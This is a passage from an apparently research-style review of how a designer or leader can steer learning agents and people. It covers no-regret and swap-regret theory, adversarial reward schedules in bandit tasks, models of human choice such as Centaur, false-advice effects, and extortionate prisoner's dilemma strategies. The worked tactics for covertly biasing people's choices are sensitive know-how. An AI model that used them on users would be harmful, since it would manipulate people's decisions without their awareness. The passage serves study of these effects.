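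A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per trial shrinks to zero as the trials go on, whatever the payoffs. A no-swap-regret algorithm does the same for swap regret, which is harder. But *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the two guarantees are equivalent when there are only two options. The only possible replacements are then to turn every choice into A, turn every choice into B, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so if neither of those gains much, the exchange can't either.

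### What a leader can gain from a learner

These measures matter because an opponent can exploit a learner that has only the weaker guarantee. The benchmark is the game's Stackelberg value, which is the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when a follower who knows that strategy picks the best reply. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a leader can earn about that much per round against any no-regret learner by repeating the same strategy, since the learner will eventually find the best reply to it.

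A leader who changes strategy over time can sometimes earn more. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed this for a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm. Such an algorithm rarely picks an option whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. In one of their examples, the seller gives the item away for the first half of the rounds, so a buyer who values it at 1/2 gains a large surplus from bidding high. For the next sixth of the rounds, the seller charges 1, and the buyer keeps paying double what the item is worth to them because high bids still have the best total payoff. With a more elaborate scheme, the seller can take almost everything the items are worth to the buyer.

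Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary games. Here is their example with Hartline's simplified analysis, using numbers for a game of 100 rounds. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down against Right, which gives it 2. But a follower who expects Down more than half the time replies with Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Down half the time or less, it can get at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

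Now suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far, which is roughly what mean-based algorithms do. The leader plays Up for 50 rounds, which raises Left's total to 5, leaves Right's at 0 and lowers Middle's to −50. Then the leader plays Down for 50 rounds. Left loses its lead within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total stays below Right's until the very end. The leader earns 2 on each of the last 45 rounds, for a total of 90. Committing to any fixed strategy in this game would earn the leader nothing.

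The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single column would have scored more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 45, because Middle would have scored 1 on each of the 45 rounds when the learner chose Right.

### Learners that resist

This wouldn't work against a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner effectively keeps a separate tally for the rounds on which it chose Right. In that tally, Middle has no earlier results counting against it and soon looks better. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that no strategy against a no-swap-regret learner earns the leader more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if it has only two options, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

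Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. If an algorithm ever incurs swap regret R, there is some game in which a leader can earn from it R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. So with one learner and one leader, the no-regret algorithms that no leader can exploit are exactly the no-swap-regret ones.

One limit of that result is that the protection may take a very long time to arrive, because small mistakes by the learner can be worth a lot to the leader. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only ε per round by choosing the option the leader prefers. If the learner's swap regret is still r per round, the leader can gain up to r/ε per round more than the Stackelberg value. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.005, the leader can gain up to 0.5 per round while the learner loses 0.005. Leaders may also need a long time to get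 close to the Stackelberg value. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the number of rounds required can grow exponentially with the size of the game against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially against no-swap-regret learners.

The simple result also fails when the learner has private information. In a Bayesian game, the learner knows something the leader doesn't that affects the payoffs, such as what an item is worth to her today. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value isn't enough to stop a leader from exploiting the learner. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) identifies a stronger measure, profile swap regret. Keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent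 exploitation in these games and in games played in several steps.

When several learners face the same leader, the leader may still gain by changing strategy over time, even if every learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of a marketplace owner who wants to profit from the sellers. They constructed algorithms that prevent the owner from gaining this way if all the sellers use them. The algorithms have to find a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) on every round, and the researchers show that any solution must involve a comparably hard computation.

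### Why equal options escape the guarantees

In the two-armed bandit, a designer could achieve a bias of 100% without violating the guarantee on either regret or swap regret, even though a single learner with two options seems like the best-protected case. With 25 rewards on each side, a person who always chooses the target earns as much as she would have earned from the other side, so her regret is zero. Her swap regret is also zero, because the only option she used was as good as the alternative.

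Ma and Zhou make the same point about a recommendation system with two equally popular products. A fair system would show them equally often, but one seller might want it to show only his. If he succeeds, the system still gets as many clicks, so showing only his product adds no regret. They add that his product can even be slightly worse. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing an option with a reward 0.01 lower per round reduces the total reward by 100, which is within the √T growth in regret that good algorithms allow over T rounds.

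The Stackelberg limit doesn't give a useful upper bound either. In this model, the designer is a leader who earns one point for each click on the target. If she commits to a 25% chance of reward on each side, the follower is indifferent between them. The definition breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the follower always chooses the target. The Stackelberg value is therefore one click per trial, and a theorem that the designer can't exceed it shows only that she can't get the target clicked on more than 100% of trials.

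A learner with a guarantee doesn't have to end up at 100%, of course. It could toss a coin on every trial and do equally well on average if the rewards were scattered at random. But a standard algorithm, exponential weights, turns out to be very easy to steer. It counts the rewards each option has carried so far, including the ones it missed, and picks the target with probability

P(target) = (1 + ε)^U / ((1 + ε)^U + (1 + ε)^V)

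where U is the target's total and V is the other side's. Hartline gives √(ln 2 / 100), or about 0.083, as a suitable ε for two options and 100 trials.

The crude schedule from Dan and Loewenstein's simulations puts the target's 25 rewards first and the other side's 25 last. After trial 25, the target leads by 25 rewards, and the algorithm has an 88% chance of choosing it. (These figures are again this reference's own calculation.) That lead doesn't fade during the next 50 trials, which have no rewards. The other side then needs all 25 of its rewards to catch up, and by then the session is over. On average, the algorithm chooses the target on 80% of trials. Over 10,000 trials, with 2,500 rewards on each side, that average rises to 98%.

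The same schedule had produced only 55% in simulated Q-learners, where an early lead gradually fades. It does much better against exponential weights, even though this learner has full feedback. Exponential weights counts every reward, but the other option is never ahead in that count before the end. The learner collects about 24.6 rewards, 0.4 fewer than either option alone would give. That is acceptable by the usual standard, since Hartline's guarantee allows a shortfall of almost 17.

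The guarantee restricts the designer only if the target is sufficiently worse than the other side. Suppose the other side yields 0.5 more reward on every trial. Each click on the target then adds 0.5 to the learner's shortfall, so a guarantee of at most 17 allows about 33 such clicks in 100 trials. If the difference is 0.1, the guarantee allows all 100. The guarantee is weaker with partial feedback. The best bound Hartline quotes for Exp3, a version of exponential weights for that case, allows a shortfall of 31 rewards over 100 trials. If each side has only 25 rewards, a learner that collected none would still satisfy that bound.

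Neither kind of regret compares the learner with the best strategy under the crude schedule, which was to change sides once and collect all 50 rewards. Regret compares the learner only with always choosing the same side. Swap regret lets the replacement depend on which option the learner chose but not on when, so it doesn't measure what a learner that always picked the target lost by failing to switch at the right time.

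## How predictable are people, and how does that limit control?

The guarantees from learning theory barely restrict a designer with equal budgets, so most of the practical limit must come from something else, most likely the difficulty of predicting people's choices. To hide one of the other side's rewards, the designer has to assign it in advance to a trial on which the person will click the target. If the designer guesses wrong, she clicks the other side instead and finds the reward.

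Suppose the designer puts both sides' rewards on the same 25 trials, the ones on which it expects her to click the target:

| | Guesses right 90% of the time | Guesses right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards she collects | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| Other side's rewards she finds | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Ratio | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

She collects 25 rewards either way, but they favour the target much less in the right-hand column. With the generalized matching equation and the median human sensitivity of 0.70, a reward ratio of 9 to 1 would give a bias of 82%, and 3 to 1 would give 68%. That equation describes settled behaviour, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, RaCaS participants collected about 19 rewards from the target and six or seven from the other side, close to the split expected if guesses were right three times in four.

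Control depends on how a model's accuracy varies across trials as well as on its average, because the designer can choose when to place rewards. If the model predicts every choice with 75% accuracy, the participant finds a quarter of the rewards hidden on the other side. A model that predicts half the choices with certainty and the rest at chance also averages 75%, but the designer could place the other side's rewards only on the certain trials and hide all of them, as long as the participant clicks the target on at least 25 of those trials.

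### Random exploration

Some wrong predictions come from a poor model and others from choices that no model could have predicted, and it is hard to tell which. People sometimes pick an option that looks worse because it might turn out to be better. In directed exploration, a person deliberately picks the option she knows less about, which a model can learn to predict. In random exploration, her choices become noisier. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, asked whether this noise is real or a pattern that the usual models are too simple to capture. They pooled data from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials of the Horizon Task.

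Each game in this task has two slot machines that give between 1 and 100 points, one of them better on average. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then gets either one free choice or six. What she learns from the first free choice could help her only if she has five more to make. Luo and colleagues compared the first free choice in the two kinds of game, when players have the same information and the only difference is how useful more information would be.

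The standard model of this choice is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + b + s)/η))

where D is the left machine's lead in average points so far, b is a bonus for whichever machine the player knows less about (negative if that is the right one), s is a preference for one side, and η is the noise. If the left machine leads by 8 points and b and s are zero, the player picks it 83% of the time when η is 5 and 69% when η is 10. Someone guessing "left" every time would be right equally often. The fitted noise was higher in long games.

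But η includes everything the model fails to explain, so a high value may only mean that the model is bad. Luo and colleagues therefore trained seven kinds of neural network on the same choices. They measured fit by pseudo-R², the share by which a model reduces prediction loss relative to a baseline that uses only how often people choose each side. The standard model scored 0.217 and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The standard model typically assigned a probability of 58% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 65% for the best network.

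If the extra noise in long games had been a hidden pattern, the networks should have gained most there and narrowed the gap between long and short games. The gap persisted whatever information the networks had:

| What the networks were given | Right in short games | Right in long games | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current game | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| The current game and the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
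| Each player's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| The current game and earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

The standard model, fitted to each person separately, predicted choices correctly 79.9% and 73.7% of the time on the two kinds of game. Networks given each player's identity were about two percentage points more accurate on both, so the gap between the two kinds of game hardly changed. Within long games, choices also became easier to predict as the end approached and exploring lost its value.

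This is good evidence that the extra variability doesn't come from using too simple a model, but it doesn't prove that the variability is pure chance. Luo and colleagues point out that they had no record of where people looked, how they fidgeted, or whether they were alert or bored, and any of these could determine a choice that looks random. A designer who sees only clicks can't tell boredom from chance. A designer with a camera might do better, though nobody has tested that here.

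The timing of the noise probably helps the designer somewhat. In a session of 100 clicks, exploring is most valuable at the start, so people should be hardest to predict then. The adversary described earlier rewarded the target during that period and saved most of the other side's rewards for later.

### What newer learner models add

Eckstein and colleagues looked for the predictable part of behaviour that Q-learning misses. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over 150 trials. They began with the best conventional learning model they could find, which had six adjustable settings, and replaced its parts with small neural networks one step at a time. These hybrid models show which restriction was holding the prediction back:

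| Model | Choices predicted (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Best conventional model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but any update rule allowed | 60.8% |
| Updates may also depend on the other options' values | 65.4% |
| Updates may depend on a flexible memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

Predictions improved when the model had a flexible memory, but hardly at all when only the formula for updating an option's value was flexible. In the model with flexible memory, the same reward can raise an option's value a lot or a little depending on what came before, and the influence of an earlier run of rewards can take several dozen trials to fade. A designer who tracks only two running estimates would miss that a reward on trial 20 could change how strongly a person reacts to one on trial 50.

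The 2020 adversary's learner model was already a recurrent network, so a better model would not necessarily have added eight points of accuracy. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had used the same method in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) to predict choices on a two-armed bandit. The hybrid models mainly explain where such a network's advantage comes from.

The shape of the update rule may matter more in other tasks. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, showed people 100 phones from an imaginary factory, some working and some defective. After each phone, people estimated the chance that the next would work. An algorithm then searched many possible formulas for the one that best described how the estimates moved. In the first study, with 455 people, it found

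change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²

where r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. In ordinary Q-learning, a success never lowers the estimate. Here it does once the estimate passes about 0.68. At Q = 0.8, one more working phone changes the estimate by 0.11 − 0.154, a drop of about 0.04. People's estimates did fall after successes when they were already high, although noisy answers would produce some of that drop by themselves, because an unusually high answer tends to precede a lower one.

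The new rule explained 20.4% of the variation in the first study, compared with 14.4% for the ordinary linear rule. In a second study with 177 people, the figures were 19.6% and 17.4%. LaFollette and colleagues also put the new rule into the models from nine published datasets, and it improved the fit in eight. If the rule holds in the bandit task, more rewards for a target that someone already rates highly are wasted. That would favour the adversary's tactic of rewarding the target heavily at first and then less often.

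Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, tried to predict choices with networks small enough to understand. Each memory unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, as a Q-learner holds one number per option. One to four units were enough for animals. In three tasks with 918 to 1,961 human participants each, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best, but even those with two to four units beat every conventional model that kept the same number of running values. The paper describes some of its improvements as numerically modest. In a task with three options, the outcome of a choice also changed people's preferences for the options they hadn't chosen. A reward on the target could therefore directly lower a person's preference for the other option, without the person ever trying it.

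The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform conventional models when trained on only one individual. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this by training a large "teacher" network on data from everyone, then training a tiny "student" network to copy its predictions for one individual. With this method, 350 trials were enough in one task with mice, which is still more than three bandit sessions provide.

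### A language model trained on human choices

All these models learn one task at a time. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a single model, also called Centaur, meant to cover any experiment that can be put into words. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B language model, trained further on written records of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. For people who weren't in its training data, its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks. It therefore typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, while the psychologists' models gave 57%.

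More computing power may not raise such figures much. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same records. On familiar experiments, the eight models they compared most closely gave people's actual choices a typical probability between 58% and 60%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before.

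Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could achieve given the randomness in people's responses. The plateau is consistent with a ceiling, but they acknowledge that it could come from the training method instead. They found no plateau on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the typical probability ranged from 36% to 45% and larger models were clearly better. A session run by an adversary probably resembles a new experiment more than a familiar one, so larger models might help a designer even if they no longer help predict ordinary sessions.

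### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

A model can predict choices very well and still be useless for planning. Suppose a task has 100 trials, and one option is better for the first half and the other for the second half. A person picks A through trial 55, notices the change, and picks B from then on. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice gets 98 of 99 predictions right, missing only the switch. But if the model generates the choices itself, starting with A, it picks A on all 100 trials.

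Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a repetition model like this to explain the difference between predictive and generative accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well a model guesses a person's next choice from their real history. Generative accuracy is how realistic a session the model produces when its own choices become the history. They then tested Centaur on both.

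In one version of the switching task, the better option gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the two swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted a simulated Q-learner's choices better than the Llama model it was based on, but when it made its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the original option to the end, and in others it chose the two options about equally often. Because the choices it predicted were simulated, this test doesn't measure how far Centaur is from real people, but people normally switch within several trials of such a change.

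On the Horizon Task, Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a model built for the task, but in free play it didn't explore more in long games, and it didn't improve over a game as people do. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's free play on this task resembled people's, but they used different measures. They looked at total rewards and at how much the model favoured the lesser-known machine, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better machine as the game went on.

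During a session, an adaptive program needs only predictive accuracy to choose its next move, because it observes each real click and can update its predictions. It needs generative accuracy earlier, when it learns its tactics from thousands of simulated sessions. The repetition model is an extreme example because it ignores rewards. Every schedule would get the same score against it, so an adversary would learn nothing, however well the model predicts real clicks. The designer of a static schedule depends even more on simulation, since a fixed list can't adjust when people behave unexpectedly.

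Small errors also add up when a model runs on its own output. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares training a model of a robot's movements to predict one step from the robot's true state with training it on long runs of its own predictions. The first method was slightly more accurate one step ahead, but its error over 368 steps was 5.9 times as large. A designer who judged learner models only by their next-choice accuracy could easily pick one that predicts long sequences of choices poorly.

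Simulated people who closely resemble real ones aren't always the most useful for training, either. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*) trained robots for driving and for handing over objects by having them practise with simulated humans. The robots sometimes performed better after practising with partners that behaved differently from those in the final test. An adversary might likewise learn more robust tactics by practising on a learner that is harder to steer than real people.

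Smaller models built for a single task have done better than Centaur at free play. Eckstein and colleagues' model with a flexible memory repeated the same choice 7.5 times in a row on average, compared with 6.9 for people and 4.5 for their hybrid with the conventional structure. An adversary trained against the conventional hybrid would expect people to leave the target sooner than they do, and would waste rewards on people who were going to stay anyway.

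### How much of the gap could better models close?

The 2020 bandit adversary achieved a bias of 76.4% in simulation but 70% with real people. That gap is the clearest opportunity for a better learner model, though differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

The 24 points between 76.4% and full control are harder to gain. The gap comes from randomness in the simulated learner's choices, the 25 rewards that must be assigned to the other side, and any tactics that training did not find. Some of the apparent randomness may be a pattern that a network with ten memory cells was too small to learn. The Horizon Task results suggest that little of it is, at least in ordinary play, since seven kinds of network were only about two points more accurate than a simple formula.

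Differences between people keep another part of the gap open. In LaFollette and colleagues' first study, the weight people gave to a new success averaged 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the same reward could move one person several times as far as another. Knowing who was playing raised the networks' accuracy in long Horizon games by about three points, but these people had played around 120 games each. A designer who meets a stranger for 100 clicks has to rely mostly on what people are like on average. One with a long record of the same person's choices could recover some of those points. (A later section covers how much people differ in their susceptibility to steering.)

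In the example at the start of this section, if better models raised the designer's hit rate from 75% to 78%, a person would find 5.5 of the other side's rewards instead of 6.25, and the bias would rise from 68% to 71%. A bias of 95% would require a hit rate above 98%. A designer can beat its average hit rate by waiting for the trials it is surest about, and steering makes people more predictable as they settle on the target. But someone who tries the other side at random on one click in ten will still find about a tenth of the rewards the designer hides there.

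## What happens when people know the schedule or suspect an opponent?

A learner model predicts clicks from earlier clicks and rewards, but people also form beliefs about where the rewards come from. RaCaS participants might have behaved differently if they had known that an algorithm was responding to their clicks. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether rewards can change an adult's behaviour without the adult noticing what earns them. Game theorists have studied a related problem, in which one player controls much of what the other earns and the other may not realise it.

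### Can a reward work unnoticed?

In 1955, Joel Greenspoon published an experiment in which students said whatever words came to mind. When a student said a plural noun, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm". The students began to say more plural nouns, but few could explain afterwards what had prompted the murmur. Many psychologists concluded that a reward could shape adults' speech without their awareness, much as it shaped the behaviour of Thorndike's cats.

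Don Dulany suspected that the interviewers had asked the wrong question. Suppose a student says "rubies", hears the murmur and decides that the experimenter wants to hear about jewels. She says "emeralds" and "pearls" and hears it again. Her theory is wrong, but following it keeps her saying plural nouns. An interviewer who asks only about plurals will class her as unaware. In Dulany's experiments, most of the students who learned had a similar theory, that the murmur meant they should stay on the same topic.

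Brewer (1972) went further in *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to every psychologist in his department at the University of Illinois. It came with a draft chapter claiming that there is "no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans." (Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's actions, and classical conditioning is learning that one event signals another.) Brewer cited experiments in which people had learned to expect an electric shock after a signal. When the experimenter told them the shocks were over, their bodily reaction to the signal typically vanished at once, whereas an automatic reflex should have faded over many trials.

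Not everyone was persuaded. *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants*, written from the operant side, compares the controversy to a barroom brawl in which the original issue gets lost. A thesis by Bulgarella argued that earlier studies had found little learning without awareness because their rewards were too weak. Its first experiment, on classical learning, offered stronger rewards and then used interviews to sort people into aware and unaware groups. Both groups scored better than a control group on a recall test, with no significant difference between them. But this result depends on the interviews having detected every theory that could have helped people.

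Later researchers tried to avoid the problem by hiding the cue. In a task from Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, a symbol flashes between two masking images, too briefly for people to see it consciously. The person then gambles or holds back. Gambling wins money after one symbol and loses money after another. According to *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), people learned to choose better even though they couldn't see the symbols. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found such learning, but only when people's attention was on the place where the symbol appeared.

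Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, checked awareness more strictly by adjusting the length of the flash for each person and asking after every trial what shape the symbol had been. People answered correctly and confidently on about 17% of trials, which the researchers analysed separately. Their hearts slowed more after a loss than after a win, a normal sign of registering an error, but only when they had seen the symbol. Skora and colleagues infer that people may be unable to learn what a symbol is worth without seeing it. They also cite earlier experiments in which learning failed under strict checks, so the positive results may come partly from occasional glimpses of the symbols.

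The evidence now leans towards Brewer's view, but that does little to protect someone in a bandit task from being influenced. She can see both sides of the screen and every outcome, and RaCaS works partly because people notice its pattern. Like the student with the jewel theory, she can be fully aware of a pattern and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, she may decide that the target side is better without suspecting why the rewards came in that order.

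### Following a rule after it stops being true

If adults learn largely by forming theories, an experimenter can give them one. In a 1979 experiment, Mark Galizio had people turn a handle to avoid losing money, with labels showing how often they needed to turn it. When the labels became false, people soon stopped following them if doing so led to losses. They kept following labels that only made them turn the handle more often than necessary, since nothing happened to show them that the labels were wrong.

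Charles Catania, Byron Matthews and Eliot Shimoff (1982) gave students two buttons that earned points, one on a ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule. Every so often the students stopped to complete sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to...". The experimenters awarded extra points for guesses that came progressively closer to a chosen answer, such as "press fast". The students then pressed in line with their guesses, even when the schedule would normally produce the opposite speed. Telling students what to write affected their pressing less reliably. People seem to trust a rule more when they think they worked it out themselves. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem noticed the same thing in the colleagues who tested their schedules.

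In the kind of task that Q-learning describes, Bradley Doll and colleagues told people that one symbol was likely to be a good choice when it wasn't. Many kept favouring it despite their own results. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* describes this as confirmation bias, in which people give too little weight to evidence against what they already believe. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* adds that the advice seems to change how people process each outcome rather than which option they prefer at the start.

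A small change to Q-learning shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone has heard that the target is good, and so uses a learning rate three times as high for its rewards as for its misses. If the target pays 25% of the time, her estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

0.25 × 3 × (1 − Q) = 0.75 × Q

This gives Q = 0.5, twice the true value. If she correctly estimates the other side at 0.25 and β is 2 as before, she picks the target about 62% of the time. So a false tip could achieve more than half of RaCaS's shift without any clever placement of rewards, at least for a learner with these invented settings.

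How long a false impression lasts also depends on how common rewards are. *The road not taken* describes experiments by Harris and colleagues with two identical options, in which the opening phase made one look better. When draws won points 75% of the time, people settled early on the better-looking one, and the false impression lasted for the whole task. When draws won only 25% of the time, people tried both options fairly evenly and corrected it. The equal-budget bandit also gives rewards 25% of the time, so people should correct a mistaken belief there unless something keeps them from finding the other side's rewards, as RaCaS and the 2020 adversary were built to do.

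Accurate advice can help people as much as false advice hurts them. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems* cites studies in which it significantly improved learning. But warning people that feedback is unreliable can make them less responsive to it. *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning* reports an experiment in which 15 people learned from feedback that was described as reliable in one condition and unreliable in the other, though it was equally reliable in both. They switched after 16% of negative outcomes when told the feedback was reliable, and after 12% when told it was unreliable. They also seemed slower to adapt to a change in the correct rule when told the feedback was unreliable, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. In a bandit task, someone who has heard that the rewards are unreliable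 might discount unrewarded choices of the target option and so try the other option less often.

### How one player can fix the relation between two scores

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people know they have an opponent, whereas in most bandit tasks they don't think of the rewards as coming from one. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

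Game theorists had long assumed that neither player could force an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They showed that player X can make the two long-run average scores satisfy

αs(X) + βs(Y) + γ = 0

whatever player Y does. X chooses the numbers α, β and γ, within limits, and needs to remember only the last round. They called these zero-determinant strategies, because the proof works by making a determinant (a number calculated from a grid of numbers) equal zero.

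One of their examples needs only a table. Suppose a program plays X and a person plays Y:

| Who cooperated last round | Program's points | Person's points | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change in program's cooperation | (Program's points − 1) − 3 × (person's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Program only | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Person only | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
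| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column counts cooperation in the last round as 1 and defection as 0. After both players cooperate, for example, the program's cooperation goes from 1 to an expected 11/13, a fall of 2/13. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column must average zero too. That gives

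s(program) − 1 = 3 × (s(person) − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player one point a round, and the program's gain above that is always three times the person's. Press and Dyson call such a strategy extortionate. The person does best by cooperating every time, which earns him 1.91 points a round and the program 3.73. If he always defects, both end up with 1. Remembering more of the game doesn't help him, because the program responds only to the last round.

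With different numbers, the program can set the person's average score no matter how he plays. If it cooperates 80%, 40%, 40% and 20% of the time after the four outcomes in the table, he averages 2 points a round. Press and Dyson point out that a player with this power could encourage any habit she wanted, such as some feature of the other player's last 1,000 moves, by slowly raising or lowering his score in response.

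These strategies influence people through feedback, but not through timing alone, because the program changes what the person's choices are worth, as the trustee does in the ten-round trust game. The program also relies on the person caring only about his own points. Press and Dyson note that if he thinks X might relent, he can refuse to cooperate and accept a loss in the hope of better terms. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, in which case both lose. If X has set her strategy and will not change it, he gains nothing by refusing.

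### Do people give in?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students played 60 rounds for money. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Some faced extortionate programs, the stronger of which used the same three-to-one relation as the example above, but with reactions twice as large. Others faced generous programs, which always cooperated after mutual cooperation and bore most of the loss when cooperation failed. A student could earn the most against either kind by cooperating in every round.

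The strongly extortionate program beat its human opponents but averaged only 19.2 cents a round, less than the 23.7 cents averaged by the strongly generous program, which earned less than its opponents did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate program and 67.7% against the generous one. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing the extortionate program refused to cooperate at all, compared with one student in 30 facing the generous one.

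Students lost money by refusing to cooperate with the strongly extortionate program. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Students in that group earned an average of €7.65, excluding their show-up fee, when always cooperating should have earned them about €11.45.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment. The generous programs gave people similar financial reasons to cooperate and were just as complicated, so slow learning doesn't easily explain why people cooperated with them twice as much. More than half of the participants also said a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

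But habit could have produced some of the same refusals. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. An extortionate program defects first and never cooperates after mutual defection, so someone who copies its last move will get stuck in mutual defection for good. To escape, he has to cooperate alone, earn nothing for a round, and hope that the program responds. The strongly generous program cooperates after 36% of mutual defections, which gives him a way out without having to cooperate first.

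*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether extortion had failed because 60 rounds were too few for people to learn that cooperating earned them more, or because people resented unfairness from an opponent they took to be human. The study assigned 32 students to each of eight conditions, which varied the program, the game length and the description of the opponent. Students played one of the two strong programs from the earlier experiment for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and the instructions called the opponent either "a fixed computer program" or just "a fixed opponent".

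| Rounds | Described as a program? | Which program scored more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 500 | No | Generous, by more |
| 60 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.94 to 2.26 |

The top row repeats the earlier result with different students in another country. More time alone didn't help extortion. In the long games where people didn't know they faced a program, cooperation with the extortionate one fell over time, so lack of practice can't fully explain the refusals. Extortion came out ahead only when people played the long game and knew they faced a program. Cooperation with it then rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

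Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Their result also fits Press and Dyson's point about going to lunch. Every participant was told that the opponent was fixed, but this is easier to believe about a program than about a person, and punishing an opponent that can't change is pointless. The experiment can't separate the first explanation, which depends on people's beliefs about the opponent's intentions, from the second, which depends on their beliefs about whether it can change.

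Whether the information harmed people depends on the comparison. It helped the program take its disproportionate share. But under the three-to-one relation the two scores rise together, so people who gave in earned more than those who held out. People in the long games with an identified extortionate program must have averaged about 1.65 points a round, compared with about 2.75 for people facing the generous program.

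People who try extortion themselves meet the same resistance. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players outscored their partners but earned less than generous players did, until a €10 bonus for winning made up the difference. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. Extortion is also more successful when one player has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one player could replace a partner. Players who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who had the position but didn't extort earned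 22.1.

### Learners that notice something is wrong

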